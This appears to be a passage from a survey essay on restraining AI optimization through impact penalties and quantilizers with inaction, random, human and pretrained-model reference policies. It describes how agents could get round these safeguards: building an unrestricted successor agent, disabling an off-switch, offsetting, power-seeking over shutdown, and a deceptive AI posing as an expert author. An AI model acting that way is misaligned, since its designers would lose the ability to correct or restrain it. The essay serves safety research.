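Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get under the i-th auxiliary function after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the null action. The auxiliary functions needn't resemble what the designers want, because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once. In the gridworld experiments, where an agent moves around a small grid of squares, as few as five randomly generated functions were enough to prevent a side effect.

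These penalties require a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing, which pure inaction seemed to avoid. Krakovna and colleagues took this prediction from a perfect simulator. They also compared three baseline states, and each has a known fault.

The *starting-state* baseline is the world as the agent found it. Penalizing departures from this baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with changes that have nothing to do with its task. In one experiment, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone, scoring 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is interference. Adding a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty based on the starting state made the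 agent knock the dish off the belt, and it scored 0.

The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But it does have a reason to undo its own work, a behavior called *offsetting*. In another experiment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in the baseline world.

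Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. Each effect counts once, and the agent has no reason to return the vase. But the simplest version of this baseline misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is just 1, because an agent that waits one step can still disable it at the next. If the comparison were with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. An *inaction rollout* fixes this by having the agent predict what would happen if it acted now or did nothing now, followed in both cases by doing nothing,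 and compare the two futures.

Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives an example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, where a car has to accelerate along a straight road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by braking and would probably incur a further penalty for it. The inaction baseline handles this case correctly because the pedestrian survives in that baseline. Designers sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its actions, as braking would here, but Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline permits desirable offsetting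 while preventing the undesirable kind.

When an agent is driving a car, comparing its actions with doing nothing can also hide smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if doing nothing on a winding road always ends in a crash, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway.

The forum post *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* describes a more deliberate way around the baseline. An agent builds a second agent and then does nothing. At every later step, the actual state and the baseline state are identical, so the penalty is zero while the second agent pursues the reward without restriction. Krakovna replied that a rollout at the moment of building would include the second agent's later actions, and that the designers could choose auxiliary functions that detect those actions. The post's author answered that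 the one-off penalty might still be smaller than the penalty for any safe way of doing the task. A reference policy of smeared inaction has the same loophole. If building a maximizer is one of the 100 changes open to the coding agent, it can build one for a one-off penalty of 9.2 nats and follow the reference policy perfectly from then on.

The strength of the penalty is also hard to tune. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine designers who start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then gradually lower it until the AI becomes useful. They might lower it a million times with no result, then skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous on the next step. There may not even be a safe range, because news that a powerful AI has done anything at all could affect economic policy or the future of AI development. Lindner and colleagues see a similar problem wherever small disturbances grow,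 as they do in the weather. Any action then leads to a very different world from inaction, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting, and a weak one may allow real damage.

Most of these faults come from using a baseline as a reference policy. In a comment under the post, Vika explains that the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen, so that the agent isn't blamed for things it didn't cause. A reference policy needs to behave well, because the agent inherits its behavior. In the same discussion, Turner suggests replacing inaction with a "dumber" policy trained to represent what normally happens. That would probably be a better default, but the designers would again have to trust a learned policy.

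### Acting at random

Acting at random avoids the infinite divergence, because every action has some probability. The simplest version gives each of *n* actions a probability of 1/*n*. This *uniform* policy favors no action, and it has the highest possible *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability defined as H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) · ln π(a). Substituting 1/*n* into the formula for KL divergence gives

KL(π‖uniform) = ln n − H(π)

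Of the policies that meet the aspiration, the one closest to uniform is therefore the least predictable. It might appeal to designers who agree with Dima and colleagues that an agent should keep some randomness in its choices.

The formula also shows that some budgets give little protection, because no policy can diverge from the uniform one by more than ln *n*. With ten actions, that limit is about 2.3 nats, so a budget of that size permits every policy, including maximization.

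Random behavior also rarely achieves anything, whether harmful or useful. A robot that sends random signals to its motors won't take over the world or make coffee. To get anything useful from such a reference policy, a quantilizer needs an extremely small *q*. Suppose an agent types on a keyboard with 50 keys, and its task requires one particular 40-keystroke command. A random typist produces that command with a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, so the quantilizer needs a *q* of that order. If another command deletes everything and takes only ten keystrokes, a random typist produces it with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The ratio-cap bound on the probability of the destructive command is then about 10⁵¹, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

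### Counting actions

A deeper problem with the uniform policy is that it depends on how the designers count actions. If an agent has ten actions and one is catastrophic, the uniform policy takes the catastrophic action 10% of the time. But suppose the designers separately list 991 versions of that action, such as pressing the same button with 991 different amounts of force. There are now 1,000 actions, and 99.1% of them are catastrophic. If the designers instead split each of the nine harmless actions into 111 versions, the catastrophic share falls to 0.1%. The world and what the agent can do to it are the same in all three cases.

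The difference carries over to an agent built on the uniform policy. The table shows a quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 whose proxy ranks the catastrophic action highest.

| How the designers list the actions | Catastrophic mass | Quantilizer's probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten actions | 10% | 50% |
| Catastrophic action in 991 versions | 99.1% | 100% |
| Each harmless action in 111 versions | 0.1% | 0.5% |

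Probability theorists have long known this difficulty from the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favors one over another. Those probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Turner and colleagues raise a similar complaint about *empowerment*, a measure of an agent's control over its future, which they call "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding."

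There is no obviously right way to divide a robot's behaviour into options to choose from at random. Its designers might spread probability evenly over motor commands, plans, or programs that the robot could run, and each would produce very different behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, remark that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Random movements mostly cancel out, so a robot that takes 10,000 one-metre steps in random directions typically ends up about 100 metres from where it started. If it instead picks a random point within ten kilometres and walks there, it usually ends up several kilometres away.

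Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the same contrast with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure from a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that picks a random screen from those it could reach in 1,000 steps, and then plays to reach it, almost always leaves the room. Achieving a randomly chosen outcome this way requires the competence that makes an AI dangerous. People who call random behavior safe are usually thinking of random button presses, which require no skill and achieve little.

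### Random programs and bounded optimizers

Programs seem a more principled unit than buttons or plans. Suppose the agent's strategy is a program given by a random string of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. A program of *n* bits then has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs are much more likely than long ones. One critic of quantilizers has used this kind of reference policy to argue that quantilizing achieves nothing new. The critic claims that a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimizer limited to strategies it can describe in *n* bits. "About" means that one of the two may need a fixed number of extra bits, *c*, to match the other.

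A random program has a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ of carrying out the best strategy that *n* bits can describe. A quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ therefore samples only strategies that score at least as well as that one, so it matches the optimizer.

The other half starts with a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ. A short program called a pseudorandom generator can produce a long, fixed list of strategies that resembles a random sample from the reference policy. About one in 2ⁿ of these strategies belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction, so the chance that none appears among the first 10 · 2ⁿ entries is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. The position of the first one can therefore almost certainly be written in *n* bits plus a few more, and the generator takes a fixed number of bits to describe. If *c* covers the generator and those few extra bits, a perfect optimizer with *n* + *c* bits can describe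 a strategy as good as one the quantilizer would sample, and it will choose that strategy or a better one.

So a quantilizer with a *q* of one in a million corresponds to a perfect optimizer with about 20 bits of output, plus the constant. The critic points out that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and found that unsatisfactory.

The two halves show that the systems are about equally good at their task, but not that they are equally dangerous. The optimizer always takes its best strategy, while the quantilizer samples within the ratio cap. If the catastrophic programs have a total probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the quantilizer runs one of them with a probability of at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With *n* = 20 and *k* = 40, that is about one in a million. With *n* = 40, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The scheme is safe only if useful strategies are a good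 deal shorter to describe than catastrophic ones. There is little reason to expect that, because "get as much of this as possible" is a short instruction and the details that would make it acceptable take a long time to spell out.

A reply to the critic was that a quantilizer is safe or clever only relative to its base distribution, and that the argument had assumed a nearly uniform one. The equivalence still holds under a different reference policy, but its meaning changes. Suppose people steer a coffee-making robot by joystick, and a quantilizer samples from the best quarter of what they do. It then resembles an optimizer with two bits of output, which can only choose among about four human attempts. That is much less worrying than an optimizer whose thousands of bits spell out an arbitrary program.

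### Unsafe plans may not be rare

Even if a reference policy is usually harmless, the few of its plans that get the task done may be dangerous. Jobst Heitzig, a researcher in the SatisfIA project, has raised this worry about agents that pick at random from all the policies that are expected to achieve a certain return. Such an agent is safe only if unsafe ways of meeting the goal are rare, and Heitzig doubts that they are rare enough.

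Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, and ten of them are catastrophic. A random plan then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic. But suppose only 30 plans meet the aspiration, including all ten catastrophic ones. An agent that picks at random from those 30 causes a catastrophe a third of the time. The ratio cap does not rule this out, because *q* is 30 in a million and the bound is therefore also one third.

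The worry is realistic for demanding goals. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might conclude that people would try to stop it, and that the most reliable plans begin by making sure they can't. Heitzig responds that a system should refuse such a task, and that for acceptable tasks it should use explicit safety criteria to choose a plan. These could include how much power or control the agent acquires. Heitzig also doubts that an agent could sample uniformly from all the adequate policies for a long task, unless it found a way to do so one step at a time.

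### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli prove a related result that explicitly covers quantilizers with a uniform reference policy. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing the agent's goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their example, from the video game *Pac-Man*, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. The ghost has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four.

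A quantilizer with *q* = 1/3 picks the best of the three outcomes, so it survives under four of the utility functions and dies under the other two. With *q* = 2/3, it picks at random from the best two. It then always survives under the two functions that rank the ghost last and survives half the time under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

The general theorem applies when one set of options, B, contains *n* copies of another, A, meaning roughly that relabeling the outcomes can turn A into *n* different parts of B. Of all the ways to rearrange a utility function's values among the outcomes, those that make the quantilizer likelier to choose from B outnumber those that make it likelier to choose from A by at least *n* to one. If staying switched on leaves an agent 500 times as many options as shutting down, then for every arrangement that favors shutting down,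 at least 500 favor staying on. Turner and Tadepalli describe this as a tendency to seek power, because an agent that keeps its options open retains more control over what happens.

The same theorem covers the exponential tilt. With a uniform reference policy, the tilt gives each option a probability proportional to exp(λ · U), a rule Turner and Tadepalli call Boltzmann rationality. They extend the result to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, so optimizing less hard doesn't remove the tendency.

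The theorem doesn't show that any particular agent will resist shutdown, because it counts utility functions without estimating how likely designers are to choose each one. It also has the same counting problem. If the game distinguished four ways of dying and still had only two fruits, most arrangements would favor death. For large real-world tasks, it seems fair to assume that an active agent has more distinct futures than an inactive one, but that depends on how we divide up the future.

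Heitzig suspects that the broader claim about every scheme based on expected utility also depends on a tacit assumption of uniform choice. That is the assumption that matters for a reference policy. Suppose Pac-Man's reference policy goes to the ghost 98% of the time and to each fruit 1% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 then goes to the ghost at least 96% of the time under all six utility functions. A default that firmly accepts shutdown can override the goal in this way, and a policy that always does nothing is the extreme case. Turner and Tadepalli exempt agents that no choice of goal can redirect. They are also less concerned about agents whose goals can redirect only their immediate actions, not final outcomes, but they expect such agents to be less useful.

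## Imitating people

An agent can learn a lot about which plans are harmful from a record of what people do, but not from inaction or random action. People who have to make money or cure a disease have many options that would score well on a crude measure but do terrible damage, and they almost never take them. Human behavior is therefore the obvious candidate for a reference policy.

### The case for copying people

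The main argument for imitating people is their track record. Large numbers of people have driven, traded and written software for decades, so designers can estimate how often they do serious harm. No such record exists for a new kind of optimizer. The world has also adapted to people. For example, engineers put barriers where drivers tend to leave the road, and banks limit how much one clerk can transfer.

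MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates. It could succeed by spreading another fatal illness, because people who die of that illness won't die of cancer. The designers might not think to forbid this. But hardly any human researcher would do it, so a quantilizer with a human reference policy is unlikely to do it either.

Demonstrations can also supply requirements that nobody wrote into the utility function. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. The designers of one earlier system tuned nine reward terms to make it drive naturally. Recordings of human driving already show what natural driving looks like. They also show conventions, such as which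 side of the road to drive on, that reasoning about safety would not reveal.

People also speed and cut corners. According to *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on teaching machines what people mean by "should", human behavior contains a lot of information about norms, but learning the behavior isn't enough to learn the norms. A reference policy doesn't have to capture the norms, though. The safety argument assumes only that people rarely do serious harm, which can be true even if they sometimes behave badly.

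### Whom to copy, and doing what

To turn human behavior into a probability distribution, the designers have to decide whose behavior to record, and recording a large group means including its worst members. If one employee in a thousand would embezzle given the chance, a reference policy based on all employees embezzles 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and a proxy that rewards money could then embezzle 10% of the time.

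The quality of the recording matters too. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained one imitator on the cars that carried the recording sensors and another on randomly chosen cars around them. When they tested both imitators in place of the sensor cars, the first reached its goal 73% of the time and collided 4% of the time, compared with 48% and 9% for the second. The sensors tracked the surrounding cars' positions less accurately, so the second imitator learned from noisier data, not necessarily from worse drivers.

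The demonstrators should also be doing the agent's task under similar conditions. People trading with play money take risks they wouldn't take with their savings. Demonstrators may also act on information the agent lacks. Suppose a doctor skips a test whenever a patient looks well, but the agent sees only the patient's chart. If the agent imitates the doctor, it learns to skip the test for some fraction of patients with the same chart, without knowing which ones looked ill.

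Even a perfect copy of a safe action can be unsafe if the agent is faster or more capable than the person. Suppose a careful clerk takes a thousand actions a day and makes a ruinous mistake once in ten million actions, or about once every 27 years. An agent with the same error rate that takes a million actions a day makes one every ten days, and its colleagues have much less time to notice each one. Plenty of people have also started on a plan to corner a market, and nearly all of them gave up or failed, but a more capable agent that copies their first steps might succeed.

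The ratio-cap guarantee assumes that an action does as much harm when the agent takes it as when a person does. If the agent's action can do up to *s* times as much harm, the guaranteed limit on the agent's expected harm rises from 1/*q* to *s*/*q* times the people's expected harm. The designers can measure the people's harm from records, but they have to estimate *s* before anyone has used the agent.

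Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that cars trained only with copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human reaction times allow. That may be safe among identical cars but not near a human driver.

Finally, the designers must choose whether the reference policy covers single actions or whole plans. Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #48*, a digest of AI safety research, warns that if an agent quantilizes each action separately, the worst-case bound grows exponentially with the number of actions. An agent that may double the probability of each action can make a sequence of 40 actions about a trillion times as likely. Shah suggests treating the whole sequence as one action instead. A quantilizer with *q* of one in a million then picks something like the best of a million plans that a person might make. Shah thinks it quite plausible that this excludes really bad outcomes, because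 a disaster can become certain only if people had at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance could still happen up to 0.1% of the time. Whole plans are harder to collect than single actions, since one recorded day of work yields thousands of actions but perhaps only one plan.

### The predictability problem

A reader of Shah's newsletter raised a more basic objection. A machine-learning system that predicts people very well will often give almost all its probability to one action, so using it as the reference policy leaves the agent almost nothing to choose from. A system that predicts people badly spreads its probability more widely, but the spread reflects the system's errors more than how people behave.

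Suppose the reference policy is a good predictor that gives one action a probability of 0.999. A 0.1-quantilizer takes that action at least 99% of the time, however poorly it scores. To avoid the action altogether, the quantilizer needs a *q* of 0.001 or less. At 0.001, it only guarantees that expected harm is at most 1,000 times the reference policy's. Any policy that never takes the action has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

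Now suppose the person would certainly take that action, but a poor predictor gives a total of 5% probability to other actions. If those actions all score higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 samples only from them. We can't use the human track record to judge how safe they are.

The same problem appears when actions vary continuously. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) covers robots that learn under a KL limit relative to a human reference policy, and models both policies as normal distributions. A limit of ε nats keeps the robot's average action within σ · √(2ε) of the human average, where σ is the standard deviation of the human policy. If people's hand positions have a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, a limit of one nat allows the robot's average position to differ from theirs by at most 7 millimetres. If the reference policy predicts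 the hand position with a standard deviation of 0.05 millimetres, the maximum difference falls to 0.07 millimetres.

How predictable people are depends heavily on the task. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's driving imitator matched the recorded action 97–99% of the time, although it had 651 combinations of steering and acceleration to choose from. Imitators of chess players match the human move only a little over half the time. They are uncertain partly because each has to cover every player of a given strength. A model given the player's identity would probably be more certain, so better prediction could make a reference policy less useful.

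The person could deliberately act at random to give the agent more options, but the reader who raised the problem asked how anyone would do that. A reply in the same discussion suggested varying the person's starting conditions instead. People often fail to choose a plan because they never thought of it, not because they decided it was bad. A very good predictor could work out what someone would do if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or they had just thought of a random word. The resulting spread of actions could serve as the reference policy.

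This seems right for tasks like planning a research project, where chance largely determines which ideas come to mind. It works less well if the varied condition is relevant to the decision. The reply gave the example of deciding whether to wear a jacket, where people would choose worse if the predictor imagined the wrong temperature. The designers also have to choose variations that leave people's judgment intact. Imagining people exhausted or frightened would produce variety, but their track record of being careful would no longer apply.

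A rival proposal in the discussion drops the model of people altogether. It gives each action a probability that depends on an impact penalty, such as the attainable utility penalty from research on side effects. One way to turn the penalty into a reference policy is

ρ(a) ∝ exp(−β · penalty(a))

where β sets how quickly the probability falls as the penalty rises. The exponential tilt of this reference policy is

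π(a) ∝ exp(λ · U(a) − β · penalty(a))

which is a randomized version of subtracting the penalty from the utility. Someone in the discussion asked what advantage the proposal had over ordinary reinforcement learning with such a penalty. The answer was that the search inside the agent would also be mild, which might prevent it from producing other optimizers, but the proposer hadn't thought much further. A quantilizer would at least add a ratio cap.

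The proposal also has the same counting problem as random action. With β = 1, an action with a penalty of 10 has a weight of about 0.000045, compared with 1 for an action with no penalty. If the designers list 100,000 versions of the penalized action, those versions have a combined weight of about 4.5, more than four actions with no penalty. An impact penalty carries much less information about what people want than human demonstrations do. Insulting a customer barely changes what an agent can achieve later, so the penalty hardly discourages it, but most human demonstrators would avoid it.

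### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers with human reference policies in three simple environments where the agent received only a proxy reward. The quantilizers imitated the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1% of human attempts by proxy reward, while a plain imitator learned from all of them. Carey also trained an optimizer on the proxy by reinforcement learning.

| Environment | Human attempts | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimizer did |
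|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring |

Carey played Mountain Car by hand and recorded the Hopper attempts with a student volunteer in about four hours. The attempts averaged less than four seconds each, so few can have been long, successful runs. The pinball games came from an existing dataset.

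The quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three environments, but only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. The other Hopper quantilizers did not improve substantially on imitation, and those in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse. The paper's claim in its abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is overstated if imitation counts as a baseline.

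Quantilizers did best in Hopper, which is not what Carey's theorems would have predicted. Only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, because the hidden reward there could never be positive. A shortage of data may explain the mismatch. The top 1% of attempts was about 38 attempts in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and only four in Video Pinball, where the imitator was a deep neural network that had to learn from images of the screen.

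The Hopper agents weren't strictly quantilizers either. Their networks predicted whether the person would push each joint forward, push it back or leave it alone, and the agents applied the average of those predictions. If people push forward half the time and back half the time, the average is no push, which they may never have chosen. A quantilizer's ratio cap rules out actions people never take, so Carey's experiments test the general idea of imitating people's best attempts, but not the quantilizer's guarantee.

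### Games

Researchers have given much stronger game-playing agents human reference policies, mainly to make the agents easier for people to play with and understand. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a weakness of imitators. The best imitator of chess players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, probably because it doesn't plan ahead as they do. An imitator of careful people might similarly lose whatever part of their caution depends on thinking ahead.

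Jacob and colleagues combined the imitators with a search program that simulates possible continuations. The program favors moves that lead to good positions, but a term equivalent to a KL penalty keeps it close to the imitator. With a well-chosen penalty, the search raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest chess imitator, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. With some settings, it both predicted moves better than the raw imitator and won more than 90% of games against it. When the penalty was too weak, the search predicted moves less accurately than the imitator did.

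They found a similar benefit in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game whose players compete for territory but need one another's help. In the version they used, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves. With a fairly strong penalty, the agent predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than the same search without a penalty. So staying somewhat close to how people play can make an agent more capable, at least in a game that requires cooperation.

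Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested the approach against people in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game pitted one AI against six people who didn't know which player it was. Among the 43 players with at least five games, two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, came first and third by a rating that accounts for opponents' strength. DORA, an agent that learned without human data, came 32nd. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing who was who, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. The results were too statistically uncertain to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

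The human reference policy did little to restrain Diplodocus's own moves. After the first turn, its penalty was 0.0001 per nat, in a game worth at most 1. The penalty for choosing a move with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy would be only about 0.0014. The agent assumed that other players might stay much closer to typical human play, and planned its own moves accordingly. Diplodocus's success therefore shows the value of a good model of people, but is little evidence about the safety of an agent that has to act like a person.

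### Driving

Driving is closer to the intended use, because collisions are a harm that designers can count. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained simulated cars in *self-play*, where one policy controlled every car in a scene. They added a small penalty for departing from an imitator trained on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes, where it controlled one car and the others replayed their recorded movements.

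The cars trained with the human reference policy collided in 14.7% of these tests, compared with 27.3% for self-play alone. The reference policy on its own collided about as often as the cars trained with it, but it reached its goal only 44% of the time, compared with their 76%. Replaying the recorded actions drove cars off the road more than 12% of the time, while the trained cars left it 2–4% of the time in self-play on the training scenes. Reinforcement learning evidently corrected some of the reference policy's faults, at least those the reward function could detect.

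In their 2026 work, Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with about 63 years of simulated driving. They varied the amount of human data, again tested the cars among recorded traffic, and compared them with an imitator trained on 52 days of driving.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Drove off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
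| Self-play with a human reference | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a human reference | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a human reference | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with a human reference | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data brought little further improvement. With a human reference policy, the remaining collisions were also less severe, and the share involving a change in speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But cars left the road about twice as often.

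The human reference also made the cars drive less hurriedly. They took an average of 64 time steps to finish, compared with 38 for self-play alone, kept larger distances and gave way at junctions. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute this to satisficing by human drivers, who want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. The reference policy supplied some of the moderation that designers might otherwise seek by setting an aspiration.

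The imitator drove most like the recorded drivers by a standard measure of realism, but crashed more than twice as often as the best of the other cars. Resembling people on average evidently doesn't guarantee driving as safely as they do. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) also used self-play with a penalty for straying from a driving model, this time a large one pretrained on human data. Its cars drove more realistically than those from earlier self-play.

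All these results come from simulation, and recorded cars can't react to what the tested car does. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the 2026 cars rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. It's also unclear whose behavior they copied, because both driving studies treat the sensor cars' movements as human demonstrations but also describe those cars as autonomous or self-driving.

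The penalty in both studies was also KL(ρ‖π), which averages over the reference policy's actions instead of the agent's. That direction gives little protection against actions that people never take. If an agent takes such an action 1% of the time and otherwise copies people exactly, KL(π‖ρ) is infinite, but KL(ρ‖π) is only about 0.01 nats. Jacob and colleagues used both directions and didn't find the choice critical, but they were measuring playing strength and the prediction of human moves, not rare catastrophes, for which the direction matters a great deal.

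### The limit on ability

A human reference policy makes an agent both safer and less capable, because it limits how likely the agent is to do things people rarely do. Suppose people have a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of a cure for some disease, and the same chance of starting a deadly epidemic. A quantilizer over whole plans with *q* of one in a million has at most a 0.1% chance of each. If the designers lower *q* to one in a billion, the agent may find the cure every time, but the guarantee no longer limits the chance of an epidemic. Which of the two the agent favors then depends only on the proxy utility, and the designers chose a reference policy because they didn't trust the proxy.

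Quantilizing repeatedly doesn't avoid the trade-off. If one quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 serves as the reference policy for another with the same *q*, the second can make an action a million times as likely as people do. Shah therefore concludes that repetition can't produce unlimited ability safely, but mentions that people might learn from the agent, become more capable, and then provide a better reference policy for the next one. For that to work, they would have to be as careful with their new abilities as with their old ones, and they would have no track record with the new ones yet.

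## A pretrained model as the reference

Recording careful people at work is slow, and each set of recordings covers only one kind of task. Developers already have models that imitate far more people on far more tasks. A *pretrained* language model, also called a base model, has learned to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web. Multiplying its predictions together gives the probability of any whole text:

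ρ(text | prompt) = Πₜ ρ(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

If an agent acts by writing plans, programs or commands for a computer, this distribution can serve as its reference policy.

No single person behaves the way this distribution describes. A prompt about making a vaccine might be the start of a scientist's notes, a thriller or a fraudulent advertisement, and a good predictor has to allow for all of them. It helps to think of the distribution as a mixture of authors:

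ρ(text | prompt) = Σ_A P(A | prompt) · P(text | A, prompt)

Here A ranges over kinds of author, including malicious ones, fictional characters, and AIs, whether real ones whose output ended up on the web or imaginary ones from science fiction. Some researchers think pretrained models work roughly this way, though the network needn't contain anything like a list of authors. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* favors the persona selection model, the theory that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining and that later training brings out one of them, the Assistant.

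In practice, the reference policy is usually that Assistant. Developers fine-tune the base model on example conversations to produce an *instruction-tuned* model, then apply reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from the tuned model. Papers sometimes call the tuned model the base model too. The tuned model seldom writes like a fraudster, but it can have faults from the tuning data as well as from the pretraining text.

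A pretrained model has several advantages over the other candidates. It already exists, and it covers almost any task people have written about. Designers can draw as many samples as their compute allows. They can also compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text, and therefore the exact log ratio between the agent and the reference, which they could only estimate if the reference were a group of people. The predictability problem is also milder, because a text can usually continue in many reasonable ways, although much of that variety is in the wording rather than the plan.

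A pretrained model lacks the track record that made human behavior attractive as a reference. Designers can count how often human drivers crash, but a pretrained model learns from web text, which mostly records what people write, not what they do. A novelist can describe a poisoning in detail without harming anyone, but an agent that wrote the same passage as a plan and carried it out would harm someone.

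### Asking for more ability

An average piece of writing won't solve a hard problem, so designers have to get something better from the model by prompting it to write as an unusually capable person, or by drawing many samples and keeping the best. Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that both methods push the model toward imitating riskier authors. A model prompted for the work of an extremely capable biologist might write as one who invents a beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Jermyn regards this as the ordinary danger of giving people more abilities. If designers draw many samples, the model may have written the best plan as a biologist more capable than anyone likely to be alive, or as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

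A made-up example shows how quickly the mixture can change. Suppose 99% of the model's plans read like the work of ordinary writers, 1% like the work of experts, and one in a million like the work of a deceptive AI. The table shows how often each kind of author meets a given standard, and how many of the plans that meet it come from the AI.

| Standard | Ordinary writers | Experts | Deceptive AI | Share of all plans that pass | AI's share of passing plans |
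|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 10% | 50% | 100% | 10.4% | 0.001% |
| Outstanding | 0.001% | 1% | 100% | 0.011% | 0.9% |
| Beyond any known expert | 0% | 0.0001% | 50% | 0.00005% | 98% |

If a quantilizer keeps only the passing plans, its *q* is the share of plans that pass. Its ratio cap holds in every row, but in the last row the bound on the AI's share is about 2, which guarantees nothing because a share can't exceed 1.

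The same arithmetic applies to prompting. If an event E has probability *q* under the reference policy, then

ρ(text | E) = ρ(text and E) / q ≤ ρ(text) / q

so conditioning on E makes no text more than 1/*q* times as likely. But a prompt is itself a piece of text, and usually an improbable one. If each token of a 30-token prompt has a probability of one tenth, the whole prompt has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and a cap of 10³⁰ is useless. Designers who prompt a model therefore need separate grounds for trusting the prompted distribution.

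Sampling is also an inefficient way to gain ability. Keeping the best of a million samples takes a million times as much computing as drawing one, and provides only about 20 bits of selection. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model. It increases the model's danger about as much as its power, and developers could probably gain more ability by training a bigger model for longer.

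A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems not built on a generative model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. They were never meant to make generative models themselves safer. The commenter thought the statistical trade-off mattered fairly little compared with the danger that the training distribution isn't safe. If it were safe, developers might avoid the extra computation of sampling by training a student model on the selected outputs.

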